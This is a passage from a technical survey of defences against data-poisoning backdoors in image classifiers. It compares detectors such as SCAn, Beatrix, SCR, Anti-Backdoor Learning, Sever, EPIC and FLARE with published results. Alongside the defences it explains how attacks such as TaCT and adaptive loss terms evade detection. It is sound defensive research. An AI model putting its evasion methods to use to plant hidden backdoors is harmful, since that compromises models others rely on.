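SPECTRE has to estimate the variation among clean images using a class that also contains poisoned ones. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduce SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), which instead estimates this variation from verified clean images of every class. They built SCAn after finding an attack that mixes poisoned and clean representations so closely that clustering fails to separate them.

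### A trigger that works on only some classes

An ordinary trigger works almost independently of the rest of the image. Tang and colleagues pasted a small box onto 200 images of German traffic signs from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and labeled them as the target class. The trained network then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class, along with 98.7% of triggered images that showed no traffic sign.

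The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) makes the trigger's effect depend on the image's content. Besides the usual poisoned images, the attacker adds cover images from other classes, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. For example, the attacker puts a sticker on stop signs and labels them "speed limit", then adds yield signs with the same sticker labelled "yield". To fit both sets of labels, the network has to combine the sticker with the features of a stop sign instead of responding to the sticker alone, so the representation of a poisoned image still depends heavily on what the image shows.

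The attack needs few cover images. With 2% of the training set poisoned and cover images making up another 0.1%, the trigger worked on 97.0% of images from the source class and 12.1% of images from other classes. Raising the share of cover images to 1% lowered the success rate on other classes to 4.7% and had almost no effect on the rate for the source class.

Tang and colleagues tested four earlier detectors on TaCT: Neural Cleanse, STRIP, SentiNet and activation clustering. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign all other images to that class. STRIP overlays an input with other images and checks whether the prediction stays the same. SentiNet pastes the most influential part of an input onto other images. These three methods rely on the trigger working on almost any image.

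The table shows each detector's false positive rate on the traffic-sign dataset, at a threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. Neural Cleanse and activation clustering test whole classes, while STRIP and SentiNet test single inputs to a trained model.

| Detector | What it judges | False alarms, ordinary trigger | False alarms, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 9.4% | 95.3% |
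| Activation clustering | Classes | 0% | 77.5% |
| STRIP | Inputs | 1.8% | 75.4% |
| SentiNet | Inputs | 0.1% | 82.6% |

On CIFAR-10, activation clustering did better but still wrongly flagged 21.1% of clean classes. Tang and colleagues treated the spectral filter as a variant of activation clustering and gave no results for it. Results from Qi and colleagues suggest that standard data augmentation may also reduce the mixing.

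### Identity and variation

SCAn models a representation r of an image in class t as

r = μ_t + ε,

where μ_t is the identity of the class and ε is the image's variation. In face recognition, the identity is what distinguishes one person from another, and the variation covers pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. People smile in much the same ways, so photographs of one person show how photographs of another are likely to vary.

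The assumption lets the defender pool clean images from all classes to estimate a single covariance matrix for the variation, S_ε. For example, 30 clean images from each of 43 classes provide 1,290 images for this estimate. Poison in the target class cannot distort the estimate because the defender takes the images from a clean reference set.

The identities and variations are not directly observable, so SCAn estimates them by expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current covariances to estimate each class's identity and each image's variation. The second uses these estimates to recompute S_μ, the covariance of the identities, and S_ε, the covariance of the variations. In one dimension, if the overall mean is zero, the first step estimates the identity of a class with m images as the class mean times mS_μ/(mS_μ + S_ε). With many images this factor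 is close to 1, so the estimate is practically the class mean.

SCAn then divides each class of the suspect training set into two groups:

1. It assigns the images to two groups at random.
2. It estimates an identity for each group.
3. It moves each image to the group with the nearer identity, using the squared distance (r − μ)ᵀS_ε⁻¹(r − μ).
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.

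Apart from the small correction to the means, this procedure is k-means with k = 2 on whitened representations. It splits clean classes too, so SCAn needs a test to decide which splits are suspicious.

### Testing one group against two

The test compares how well one group fits a class with how well two groups fit it. SCAn takes each image's squared distance from the identity of the whole class and subtracts the image's squared distance from the identity of its own group. The sum of these differences over all images, J, is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two models. A large J means two groups fit much better than one.

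Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, derived a simple formula for J when the groups match the n₁ clean and n₂ poisoned images in a class of N:

J = (n₁n₂/N) × D²

Here D is the distance between the two group means after whitening. J therefore depends on both the number of poisoned images and their distance from the clean ones.

To decide whether J is unusually large, SCAn compares the classes with one another. Its anomaly index is

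J* = |J − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the median is taken over all classes and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the classes' J values from that median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation if the values follow a normal distribution. SCAn flags a class if J* exceeds e², or about 7.39, which would happen less than once in a billion times by chance under that distribution.

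Suppose the representations have one dimension, each class has 1,000 images, and the variation has a variance of 1. In a clean class, the best split cuts through the middle and gives a J of about 640. Across clean classes, J varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30. The table adds two poisoned classes, both with the poison centred six units from the clean mean.

| Class | Best split | J | Anomaly index |
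|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Through the middle | 640 | 0 |
| 50 poisoned images | Between clean and poisoned | 1,710 | 36 |
| 10 poisoned images | Through the clean images | 730 | 3 |

With 50 poisoned images, the formula gives a J of 950 × 50/1,000 × 36, or 1,710, and SCAn flags the class. With ten poisoned images at the same distance from the clean ones, separating the poison would give a J of only 356, so the best split divides the clean images instead and SCAn does not flag the class.

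The example also shows why classes must be compared with each other. Tang and colleagues first rescale J using a theorem by which a clean class should have an average J equal to the number of extra parameters in the two-group model. That number is 1 here, but J is 640 because the algorithm chooses the split that favours two groups. This mismatch doesn't affect J*, because the rescaling is the same for every class and cancels out.

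### Results and attempts to evade SCAn

Across 1,376 poisoned traffic-sign models, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes at a threshold that caught 95% of the classes poisoned with TaCT. Across 320 CIFAR-10 models, it wrongly flagged none. SCAn also found the target class on ImageNet and on MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset. Clean face classes with pictures of the same person as a baby and as an adult had a higher J* than other clean classes, but it was still well below that of the poisoned classes.

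SCAn can also check inputs one at a time after training, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it becomes reliable only after processing about 50 triggered images.

Most experiments used a clean reference set of 1,000 images or 10% of the dataset. A clean set of 0.3% was enough against a single trigger, and SCAn still worked when 17% of the supposedly clean images were poisoned. Attacks on several classes require more clean data because they raise J for many classes. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when the attacker used eight triggers with different targets. It needed a clean set of 18% to detect an attack on 21 of the 43 traffic-sign classes.

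Once more than half the classes are poisoned, the median reflects the poisoned classes and the index stops working. The attack then becomes easier to notice in other ways. On ImageNet, the attack lowered the network's accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%, and its own success rate fell from 99.3% to 58.4%.

Tang and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks. In the first, an attacker trains substitute models to estimate S_ε and then designs a trigger around it. They trained 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights and found that the differences between the S_ε matrices were about as large as the matrices themselves. They concluded that an attacker could not estimate the matrix accurately. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks with the same neurons in a different order would have different matrices but identical J values, so an attacker may be able to predict J without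 knowing S_ε.

The second attack repeatedly adjusted the trigger to reduce J*, poisoning and retraining a network each time. After 10,000 steps and a month on two GPUs, J* had not fallen meaningfully. The search changed only the trigger pattern, so it provides little evidence about attacks that also change how the attacker distributes or labels the images.

### Why products of features can reveal more than means

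SCAn depends on a difference between the means of the clean and poisoned images. Ma and colleagues argue that this difference can shrink when every image has its own trigger, because different triggers affect the representation in different ways. They also found that about 60% of the features they tested did not follow a normal distribution, which both SCAn and SPECTRE assume.

The Beatrix detector uses products of features. Suppose a layer has two features, and clean images of the target class have the values (1, 3) or (3, 1) equally often. Poisoned images have (1, 1) or (3, 3) equally often, depending on their trigger. Both groups have a mean of (2, 2), and each feature alone has the same distribution in both. But the product is always 3 for clean images and either 1 or 9 for poisoned ones, so it identifies every poisoned image.

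More generally, the average product matrix of a set of vectors x is

E[xxᵀ] = μμᵀ + S,

where μ is their mean and S their covariance. The products therefore reflect differences in covariance as well as in means. For a trigger that varies between images, it's enough that the different versions disturb the usual relationships between features, even if their effects on the mean cancel out.

In a convolutional network, each feature is a channel with an activation at every position in the image. For every pair of channels, including each channel paired with itself, Beatrix multiplies the two activations at each position and sums the products. These sums form a Gram matrix. Beatrix repeats the calculation after raising all activations to the power p, then takes the p-th root of each entry.

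Higher powers give more weight to strong activations. If one channel has an activation of 1 at four positions and another has an activation of 2 at a single position, their diagonal entries are both 4 in the first-order matrix, but about 1.4 and 4 in the fourth-order matrix. Ma and colleagues found that detection stopped improving once they included the first four orders, so they used those four in most experiments.

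### How Beatrix scores images and classes

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries in each Gram matrix, or 525,312 over four orders. Estimating a covariance matrix for so many values from a few dozen clean images would be hopeless, so Beatrix treats each entry separately:

1. For each class and each entry, it computes the median and the MAD over the clean reference images.
2. It allows a range of ten MADs on either side of the median. An entry within the range has a deviation of zero, and an entry outside has a deviation equal to its distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit.
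3. It averages the deviations over all entries to give the image a score.
4. It sets the threshold by repeatedly holding out some of the clean images and scoring them against the rest. A threshold at the 95th percentile should wrongly flag about 5% of clean images.

To find the target class, Beatrix divides each class into flagged and unflagged images and tests whether the two groups follow the same distribution. The test, regularised maximum mean discrepancy, compares the average similarity of pairs within each group with that of pairs across the groups. The similarity of x and x′ is exp(−β‖x − x′‖²), which makes the test sensitive to differences in shape and spread as well as in means. Beatrix then computes an anomaly index over all classes and applies the same threshold as SCAn, e².

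### Tests on triggers that vary between images

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, faces and ImageNet, with 30 clean images per class. The counts below follow from the rates they published for the Dynamic and ISSBA attacks. Each infected model has one target class.

| Attack and dataset | Target classes | Found by SCAn | Clean classes flagged by SCAn | Found by Beatrix | Clean classes flagged by Beatrix |
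|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, traffic signs | 43 | 19 | 41 | 41 | 6 |
| Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| ISSBA, ImageNet | 20 | 8 | 3 | 17 | 0 |

With a fixed trigger, the two methods were nearly equal. Beatrix found 97.7% of the target classes on the traffic signs and SCAn 95.9%.

On individual CIFAR-10 images under the Dynamic attack, Beatrix detected 99.0% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged about 5% of the clean ones, while SCAn detected 28.6% and wrongly flagged about 45%. These images were inputs to an already trained model, so the figures don't directly measure how well Beatrix cleans a training set. The original Dynamic attack also requires the attacker to control the training process.

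An ablation supports the argument about means. When Ma and colleagues replaced the kernel test with a distance that assumes normal distributions, Beatrix found only one of the ten target classes on CIFAR-10. When they instead replaced the median and MAD with the mean and variance, it found only five.

Beatrix could still identify the target class with eight clean images per class, or with 30, five of them poisoned. It performed worse on speech commands, where it detected 77.5% of triggered recordings at a 5% false-alarm rate.

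In the paper's adaptive attack, the attacker controls training and adds a term to the loss that pulls the Gram matrices of poisoned images towards those of clean images from the target class. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where an unpoisoned network had an accuracy of 94.5%.

| Weight of the added term | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Triggered images caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
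| 0.05 | 92.7% | 98.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.1 | 91.8% | 96.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 69.5% | 85.1% | 14.0% |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that the strongest setting ruins the model's accuracy. But at a weight of 0.5, the model loses fewer than five points of accuracy and the attacker avoids detection almost half the time. The same setting was less effective on the traffic signs, where Beatrix detected 93.6%.

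### Strengthening the backdoor in the base model

Both detectors depend on how strongly the base model has learned the trigger. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the trigger changed the activations of the most affected neurons. Across several attacks, detectors and poison levels on CIFAR-10, this change had a correlation of 0.71 with the detectors' AUC.

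Zhang and colleagues trained the base model with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. SAM increased the trigger's effect on the neurons that already responded to it. It also made the representations of clean images vary more, so they whitened the representations. Together, the two changes raised the detection rate by an average of 34 percentage points.

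### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Later tests have been less favourable to both methods. *CatBack* (2025) describes an attack on models for tabular data that evaded Beatrix. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *SCR*, which proposes a rival detector. They tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They gave every method that requires clean data 30 clean images per class, and they gave SPECTRE the true target class and number of poisoned images. The table gives detection rates.

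| Dataset and attack | SCAn | Beatrix | Beatrix with SAM | SPECTRE | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | Wrong class | 46.5% | 91.0% | 91.8% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100, TaCT | Wrong class | 3.2% | 17.6% | 85.2% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, TaCT | Wrong class | 35.0% | 79.0% | 89.0% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 95.9% | 87.9% | 99.5% | 80.4% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, ISSBA | 99.6% | 6.3% | 71.2% | 82.9% | 100% |
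| Tiny ImageNet, ISSBA | 97.1% | 87.9% | 84.7% | 67.6% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, all attacks | 40.0% | 81.2% | 83.2% | 86.0% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, all attacks | 65.9% | 37.4% | 68.8% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, all attacks | 65.7% | 53.7% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 99.8% |

SCAn failed to identify the target class in 13 of the 30 settings, including all three with TaCT, the attack it was designed to detect. In the other 17, it removed at least 90% of the poisoned images and almost no clean ones. Its weak point is therefore the test that chooses the class rather than the division into two groups.

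The failure on CIFAR-10 is surprising because Tang and colleagues had also used 1,000 poisoned and 1,500 cover images on that dataset. But they used a different network and 1,000 clean images instead of 300. They also reported false alarms at thresholds chosen to reach a given detection rate. A defender cannot choose thresholds this way without knowing which classes are poisoned. Implementation choices may also matter. The version of SCAn in BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, leaves both the layer and the number of clean images to the user (*detection_pretrain.scan*).

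The ISSBA results reverse those of Ma and colleagues. SCAn removed almost all the poison from all three datasets, while Beatrix nearly failed on CIFAR-100. A trigger that differs from image to image can evidently still shift the mean in a consistent direction. SAM helped Beatrix much more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where it lowered the detection rate for the blended attack from 96.2% to 72.8%.

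SCR replaces SCAn's fixed class identity with a separate estimate for each image, a weighted average of the representations of clean images from the same class. It chooses the weights so that the average approximates the image's own representation. It then subtracts this average and estimates, for each class, a shift that some of the remainders share. SCR flags a class as suspicious if its shift is unusually large compared with those of the other classes. When Yang and colleagues used the plain mean of the clean images instead of the weighted average, the average detection rate fell to 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

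SCR also depends on a test to choose the right class, and that test assumes the attack has a single target. Without the test, SCR wrongly removed between 47% and 63% of clean images. Even with it, SCR removed 5.9% of the clean images under TaCT on CIFAR-10, nearly three for every poisoned one. Yang and colleagues included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the results don't cover weaker backdoors.

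## Loss, gradients and forgetting as warning signs

Most of the detectors so far examine a base model's representations after training. A defender can also track examples during training by computing each one's loss and the gradient of that loss after every epoch. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the example's label, and the gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to fit the example better. The usual cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the label. This loss is about 0.01 when p is 99%, 0.69 when p is 50% and 3.0 when p is 5%.

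### Triggers that the network learns first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned and compared the average loss of poisoned and clean images. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones under all nine attacks, and under six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. The loss on poisoned images fell more quickly for attacks with a higher success rate and, in a test with the BadNets patch, when more of the dataset was poisoned.

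This fits the shortcut explanation, because many clean images require features that take longer to learn than a rule about the trigger.

Li and colleagues found that deleting the images with the lowest loss after, say, five epochs does not work as a defense. Poisoned images have a low loss on average, but some still have a high loss and escape the filter. Certain attacks need only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so they can still succeed if the filter misses that many. Waiting longer doesn't help, because after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too.

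Their isolation step, local gradient ascent, changes the training objective to keep the two groups apart. For an example with loss ℓ, the network minimises

sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ,

where γ is a threshold that they set to 0.5. Above the threshold this is ordinary training. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. Clean images therefore hover around a loss of 0.5, or a probability of about 61%, while poisoned images drop well below it.

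The same rule applies to the poisoned images, but their loss stays low because, according to Li and colleagues, it falls too quickly for the rule to hold it at the threshold. The shape of the cross-entropy loss probably contributes. Its gradient with respect to the network's raw score for the label has a size of 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. This is 0.39 at a loss of 0.5 but only 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. Once a few updates have brought a poisoned image's loss close to zero, the reversed objective barely changes it.

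After 20 epochs, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. The table shows what share of them were poisoned when 10% of the training images had a BadNets patch.

| Dataset | Ordinary training (γ = 0) | Local gradient ascent (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| German traffic signs | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 21% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the isolated 1% is 500 images, and the dataset contains 5,000 poisoned ones. Even if all 500 are poisoned, the method detects only 10% of the poisoned images. When Li and colleagues deleted the 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Deleting 20% of the dataset lowered it to 11.2%, but at least half of those 10,000 images were clean.

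Anti-Backdoor Learning trains on the whole dataset for another 60 epochs, then spends 20 epochs raising the loss on the isolated images while lowering it on the rest, which breaks the link between the trigger and the label. This reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 3.0% without lowering accuracy on clean images.

The precision figures in the table are for one easy trigger. After the full procedure on CIFAR-10, the blended attack still succeeded 16.2% of the time and the Dynamic attack 18.5%. Li and colleagues suspect that a blended pattern resembles natural variation in a photograph's background. Still, when each method selected 1% of the images, isolation by loss was more precise than activation clustering and spectral signatures against all six attacks compared. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could keep the poison's loss above the threshold.

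### Poison that keeps a high loss

Wrong labels produce the opposite pattern. If a photograph of a dog has the label "truck" and carries no trigger, what the network learns from other dogs contradicts that label, so the loss stays high until the network memorises the image. A filter for such errors removes the examples with the highest loss. Li and colleagues cite Shen and Sanghavi (2019), who found that early in training, networks are more accurate on clean examples.

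Some backdoors behave more like wrong labels than like the attacks above. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines two of them. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger shifts each image's label to the next class in a fixed order, so on CIFAR-10 a triggered cat is labeled a deer and a triggered deer is labeled a dog. In an untargeted attack, each poisoned image gets a random label.

In networks trained on CIFAR-10, BadNets patch and WaNet attacks with a single target class both soon succeeded almost every time. In the all-to-all and untargeted versions, the attack success rate stayed below the accuracy on clean images during the first ten epochs, and for the untargeted attacks it was close to zero.

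The way these two attacks assign labels may explain why the network can't fit their poisoned images quickly. In an all-to-all attack, the network has to recognise an image's original class before it can shift the label. In an untargeted attack, the trigger carries no information about which of the ten labels an image has. A network that has learned only the trigger can do no better than give each label a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.3. To reach a lower loss, it has to memorise the images one by one.

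A defender who filters by the wrong rule makes the problem worse. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned and have a high loss. Deleting the 10,000 images with the lowest loss removes only clean images and raises the poisoned share of the dataset from 10% to 12.5%.

Deleting the examples with the highest and lowest losses would remove more clean data than deleting from only one extreme, and could still miss poison with a typical loss. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested clean-label poisons made by gradient matching, which alters images so that their gradients match the gradient the attacker needs. Deleting the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed many clean images but did not eliminate the poisons that made the attack work.

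*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of five criteria for selecting clean data on CIFAR-10, taken from the earlier study Meta-Sift. None of the criteria isolated clean data precisely enough, and several did worse than random selection under at least one attack. A criterion that favors poisoned examples over clean ones would produce such a result, although other faults could too.

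### Three images followed through training

The table gives invented losses for three images, all labelled "cat", during the first 20 epochs of ordinary training.

| Image | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 5 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a trigger | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blurry cat | 1.90 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Dog, mislabelled by accident | 2.53 | 3.22 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.22 |

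A low-loss filter would catch the car easily at epoch 2, when the blurry cat's loss is 1.17 higher than the car's. By epoch 20 the gap is only 0.10. Local gradient ascent would keep the blurry cat's loss near 0.5, preserving most of the gap. A high-loss filter would remove the dog first, probably the blurry cat next, and the car last.

The same record gives two other ways to describe an example. Toneva and colleagues (2019) define a forgetting event as a moment when the network misclassifies a training example that it classified correctly the previous time. Suppose for simplicity that the network classifies an image correctly when it gives the image's label a probability above one half, which means a loss below 0.69. The blurry cat then has one forgetting event, between epochs 5 and 10. The car has none because the network learns it at once and retains it. The dog also has none, but because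 the network never learned it, so a defender has to count such examples separately.

A training-dynamics map plots each example by its confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the network assigns to the example's label over the recorded epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability.

| Image | Confidence | Variability | Forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|
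| Car with a trigger | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Blurry cat | 0.47 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Dog, mislabelled by accident | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 (never learned) |

The car ends up among the examples with high confidence and low variability, where easy clean images also belong, so position on the map is weak evidence of poisoning. For gradient-matching poisons, the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that looking at the low-confidence end would not help either.

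These measures also depend on when the defender records the loss. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, trained a network to distinguish frogs from planes and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled as planes, which acted as a crude backdoor. The median loss of the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch. A defender who records the loss once per epoch would see only one value from that range.

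### A spectral score for gradients

Sever, from Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, applies the robust statistics behind SPECTRE to gradients. If outliers are to change the trained model much, their gradients have to be large and point in a consistent direction. Sever looks for that direction:

1. It trains the model and computes the gradient gᵢ of every example's loss at the final weights.
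2. It scores the gradients as Tran and colleagues score representations. The score is ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)², where ḡ is the average gradient and v the top singular vector of the centred gradients.
3. It removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

The theoretical version of Sever draws a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, and stops when the scores are small enough. The version used in the experiments removes a fixed share of the examples in each round, for a fixed number of rounds.

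This limits the damage for the same reason as in robust mean estimation. At the end of training, the average gradient over the whole dataset is close to zero, so the clean and poisoned gradients must nearly cancel. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, their average gradient must be about 99 times as long as the clean average and point in the opposite direction, which raises the variance along that direction.

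The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues for Sever has the same form as their guarantee for the mean. If the variance of the clean gradients is at most σ² in every direction, Sever finds weights at which the true average gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε, apart from the error of ordinary training. The bound does not depend on the number of weights. For a neural network, however, a small gradient does not guarantee a good model.

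The experiments with Sever used ridge regression, a form of linear regression, and a support vector machine, a linear classifier. The attacks were meant to increase test error rather than plant a backdoor.

| Task | Outliers | Error without outliers | Error with Sever | Error with other defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug activity (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam classification | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |

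One of the defences compared with Sever removed the examples with the highest loss. Coordinated outliers can have a lower loss than genuine data, so on synthetic data the worst attack against this defence raised the test error above 30% with 1.5% outliers. The worst attack against Sever raised it to 9.05%.

With 3% outliers in the spam data, two rounds of Sever failed against six of the 48 attacks, leaving an error of up to 13.5%. In the first round, the classifier fitted some of the outliers correctly, so they had no loss and no gradient. Sever could detect them only after it had removed others. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases.

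A backdoor in a neural network could make this problem much worse. If the network learns the trigger within two epochs, all the poisoned examples may have gradients near zero by the end of training, and Sever would have little to detect. The published experiments do not include this case.

### Poisons with isolated gradients

Sever relies on the poisoned gradients being similar to one another, whereas EPIC, the defence proposed by Yang and colleagues, removes examples whose gradients are unlike any others. EPIC is designed for clean-label attacks, most of which have no trigger and aim to change the prediction for one particular test image.

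Yang and colleagues found that a gradient-matching attack on a network trained from scratch needed only 8% of its 500 poisons to succeed. The attacker can change each image only slightly, and for most images a slight change is not enough to imitate the required gradient. The effective poisons start from different images and approach that gradient along different paths, so after a few epochs their gradients resemble neither those of their own class nor one another's.

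EPIC first trains for 10 to 30 epochs and then repeats the following steps at regular intervals:

1. For each example it computes gᵢ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer, which is much cheaper than the gradient for all the weights.
2. Within each class, it chooses a set S of central examples, called medoids, by adding one at a time to increase F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ∈S (c − ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖). The constant c keeps every term positive or zero, and F is large when each example has a medoid nearby.
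3. It assigns every example to its nearest medoid.
4. It deletes each medoid that has no example assigned to it except itself.

Choosing 10% of a class of 5,000 images as medoids gives 500 groups. A typical clean image shares its group with others, while an isolated poisoned image is alone in its group.

The table gives average results on CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent is a clean-label backdoor attack, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds the target image with poisons in representation space. In transfer learning, the network is already trained and the defender trains only a new last layer.

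| Attack | Training | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 45% | 1% | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| Sleeper Agent | From scratch | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 86% | 1% | 94.7% | 94.8% |

Accuracy falls by between four and seven percentage points when the network trains from scratch, though Yang and colleagues describe the loss as slight. A milder setting, with medoids for 10% of the data, reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack to 2.3%, with an accuracy of 92.5%. On the same data, the attack's success rate was 10% with spectral signatures, at an accuracy of 93.0%, and 11% with activation clustering, at an accuracy of 90.9%.

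To evade EPIC, an attacker would need poisons whose gradients form groups. Yang and colleagues expect this to be too difficult for clean-label attacks, though they did not test it. An ordinary patch trigger may produce such groups without extra effort, since all the poisoned images share the same cue and label. EPIC would then probably keep most of them, while a score based on a common gradient direction, like Sever's, would have a better chance of detecting them early in training.

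### Tracing a suspicious prediction to its source

Influence estimation measures how much each training example contributed to the model's prediction for one test input. If that input contains the trigger, the poisoned examples should be among the most influential. A common estimate, TracInCP, uses saved copies of the model from several points in training:

Σₜ (ηₜ/b) gᵢ(t) · g_test(t)

Here gᵢ(t) and g_test(t) are the gradients for the training example and the test input at saved copy t, ηₜ is the learning rate and b is the number of examples per update. A training example gets a high value if fitting it also moved the model towards the prediction in question.

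Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that this estimate and several others fail for the same reason that Sever could. Gradients shrink along with the loss, so the estimates assign little influence to examples that the model fits confidently. In the experiment with frogs and planes, a network trained without the handwritten zeros called such images planes about half the time, while one trained with 150 of them always did. The zeros in the training set were responsible for the prediction, yet none of the four standard estimates consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

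Their correction divides each gradient by its length:

GAS = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) (gᵢ(t) · g_test(t)) / (‖gᵢ(t)‖ ‖g_test(t)‖)

Suppose at one saved copy of the model the test gradient is (2, 0), a poisoned example has the gradient (0.01, 0) and a hard clean example has (3, 4). TracInCP's dot products with the test gradient are 0.02 for the poisoned example and 6 for the clean one. Dividing each product by the lengths of both gradients gives 1 and 0.6, so the poisoned example ranks first. In the experiment, the top five examples under every corrected estimate were all zeros.

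A second version makes the correction separately for each layer. In one image network, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the weights but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length for a triggered image. This imbalance could hide useful signals in the other layers.

The defender need not know in advance which input contains the trigger. For most inputs, the influence values are roughly normally distributed, but for a triggered input the poisoned examples form a separate group at the high end. Hammoudeh and Lowd subtract the median from each value, divide by a robust measure of spread, and flag inputs that have an unusual number of very high scores. They then delete the training examples above a cutoff, retrain, and repeat until the suspicious prediction changes.

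The tests covered four attacks. Given a target input, the corrected scores ranked the poison almost perfectly for a backdoor in speech recognition and for a text attack that used 50 poisoned examples among more than 67,000. For a backdoor and a clean-label attack on images, the scores identified most of the poison, far more than the standard estimates did.

The procedure continues until the prediction on the analysed input changes, so it always succeeds on that input. But the defender needs at least one triggered input to start from, so the method is better suited to investigating after an attack than to cleaning a dataset beforehand. An attacker could also insert examples designed to provoke needless deletions, so Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on deletions that triggers human review.

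### Trajectories and multiple layers in newer methods

FLARE, the detector from Hou and colleagues, responds to their finding that some triggers are not easy to learn. They also found that the layer at which poisoned and clean images separate differs from attack to attack, so FLARE uses all the hidden layers:

1. It rescales the activations to a common range, using statistics that the network's batch normalisation layers store during training.
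2. It takes one unusually large or small value from each channel and joins these values into a vector for each image.
3. It reduces the number of dimensions and leaves out features from the last few layers until clean images from different classes lie close together.
4. It splits the entire dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poison. A cluster is stable if it stays in one piece over a wide range of densities.

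Most detectors compare only images with the same label. FLARE pools images from all classes, which should help against an untargeted attack, where 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images would be spread across ten classes with only about 50 in each. The poisoned images still share a trigger, so they can form one compact cluster when pooled. Hou and colleagues report that FLARE is effective against 22 attacks, including all-to-all and untargeted ones, and it needs no clean reference set.

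They also describe Telltale, a method that clusters examples by how their loss changes throughout training. This uses more information than the loss at one epoch and works for tasks other than classification. According to Hou and colleagues, its developers concentrated on attacks with a single target class and on clean-label attacks, and did not address all-to-all or untargeted attacks.

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies on the network learning the trigger quickly. The method trains a model briefly, adds random noise to each image several times, and averages the largest change in any class's probability across the noisy copies. The probabilities should change less for poisoned images because the trigger survives the noise. A set of clean images is used to choose the threshold for flagging an image as poisoned.

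Some detectors judge each image separately because statistics for a whole dataset become unreliable when some classes are much larger than others. On handwritten digits, activation clustering detected 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but 31.5% when it was 100 times the size. A filter that isolates a fixed share of low-loss examples may have a similar weakness, since easy clean images from a very large class could fill the quota.

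SAGE compares each image with a few that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, rather than using training signals. Against three clean-label attacks without triggers, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. Han and colleagues use the confirmed poisons only to measure similarity, but a defender who had some could also check whether their loss was unusually low or high before choosing a filter.

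## Poisons whose labels look correct

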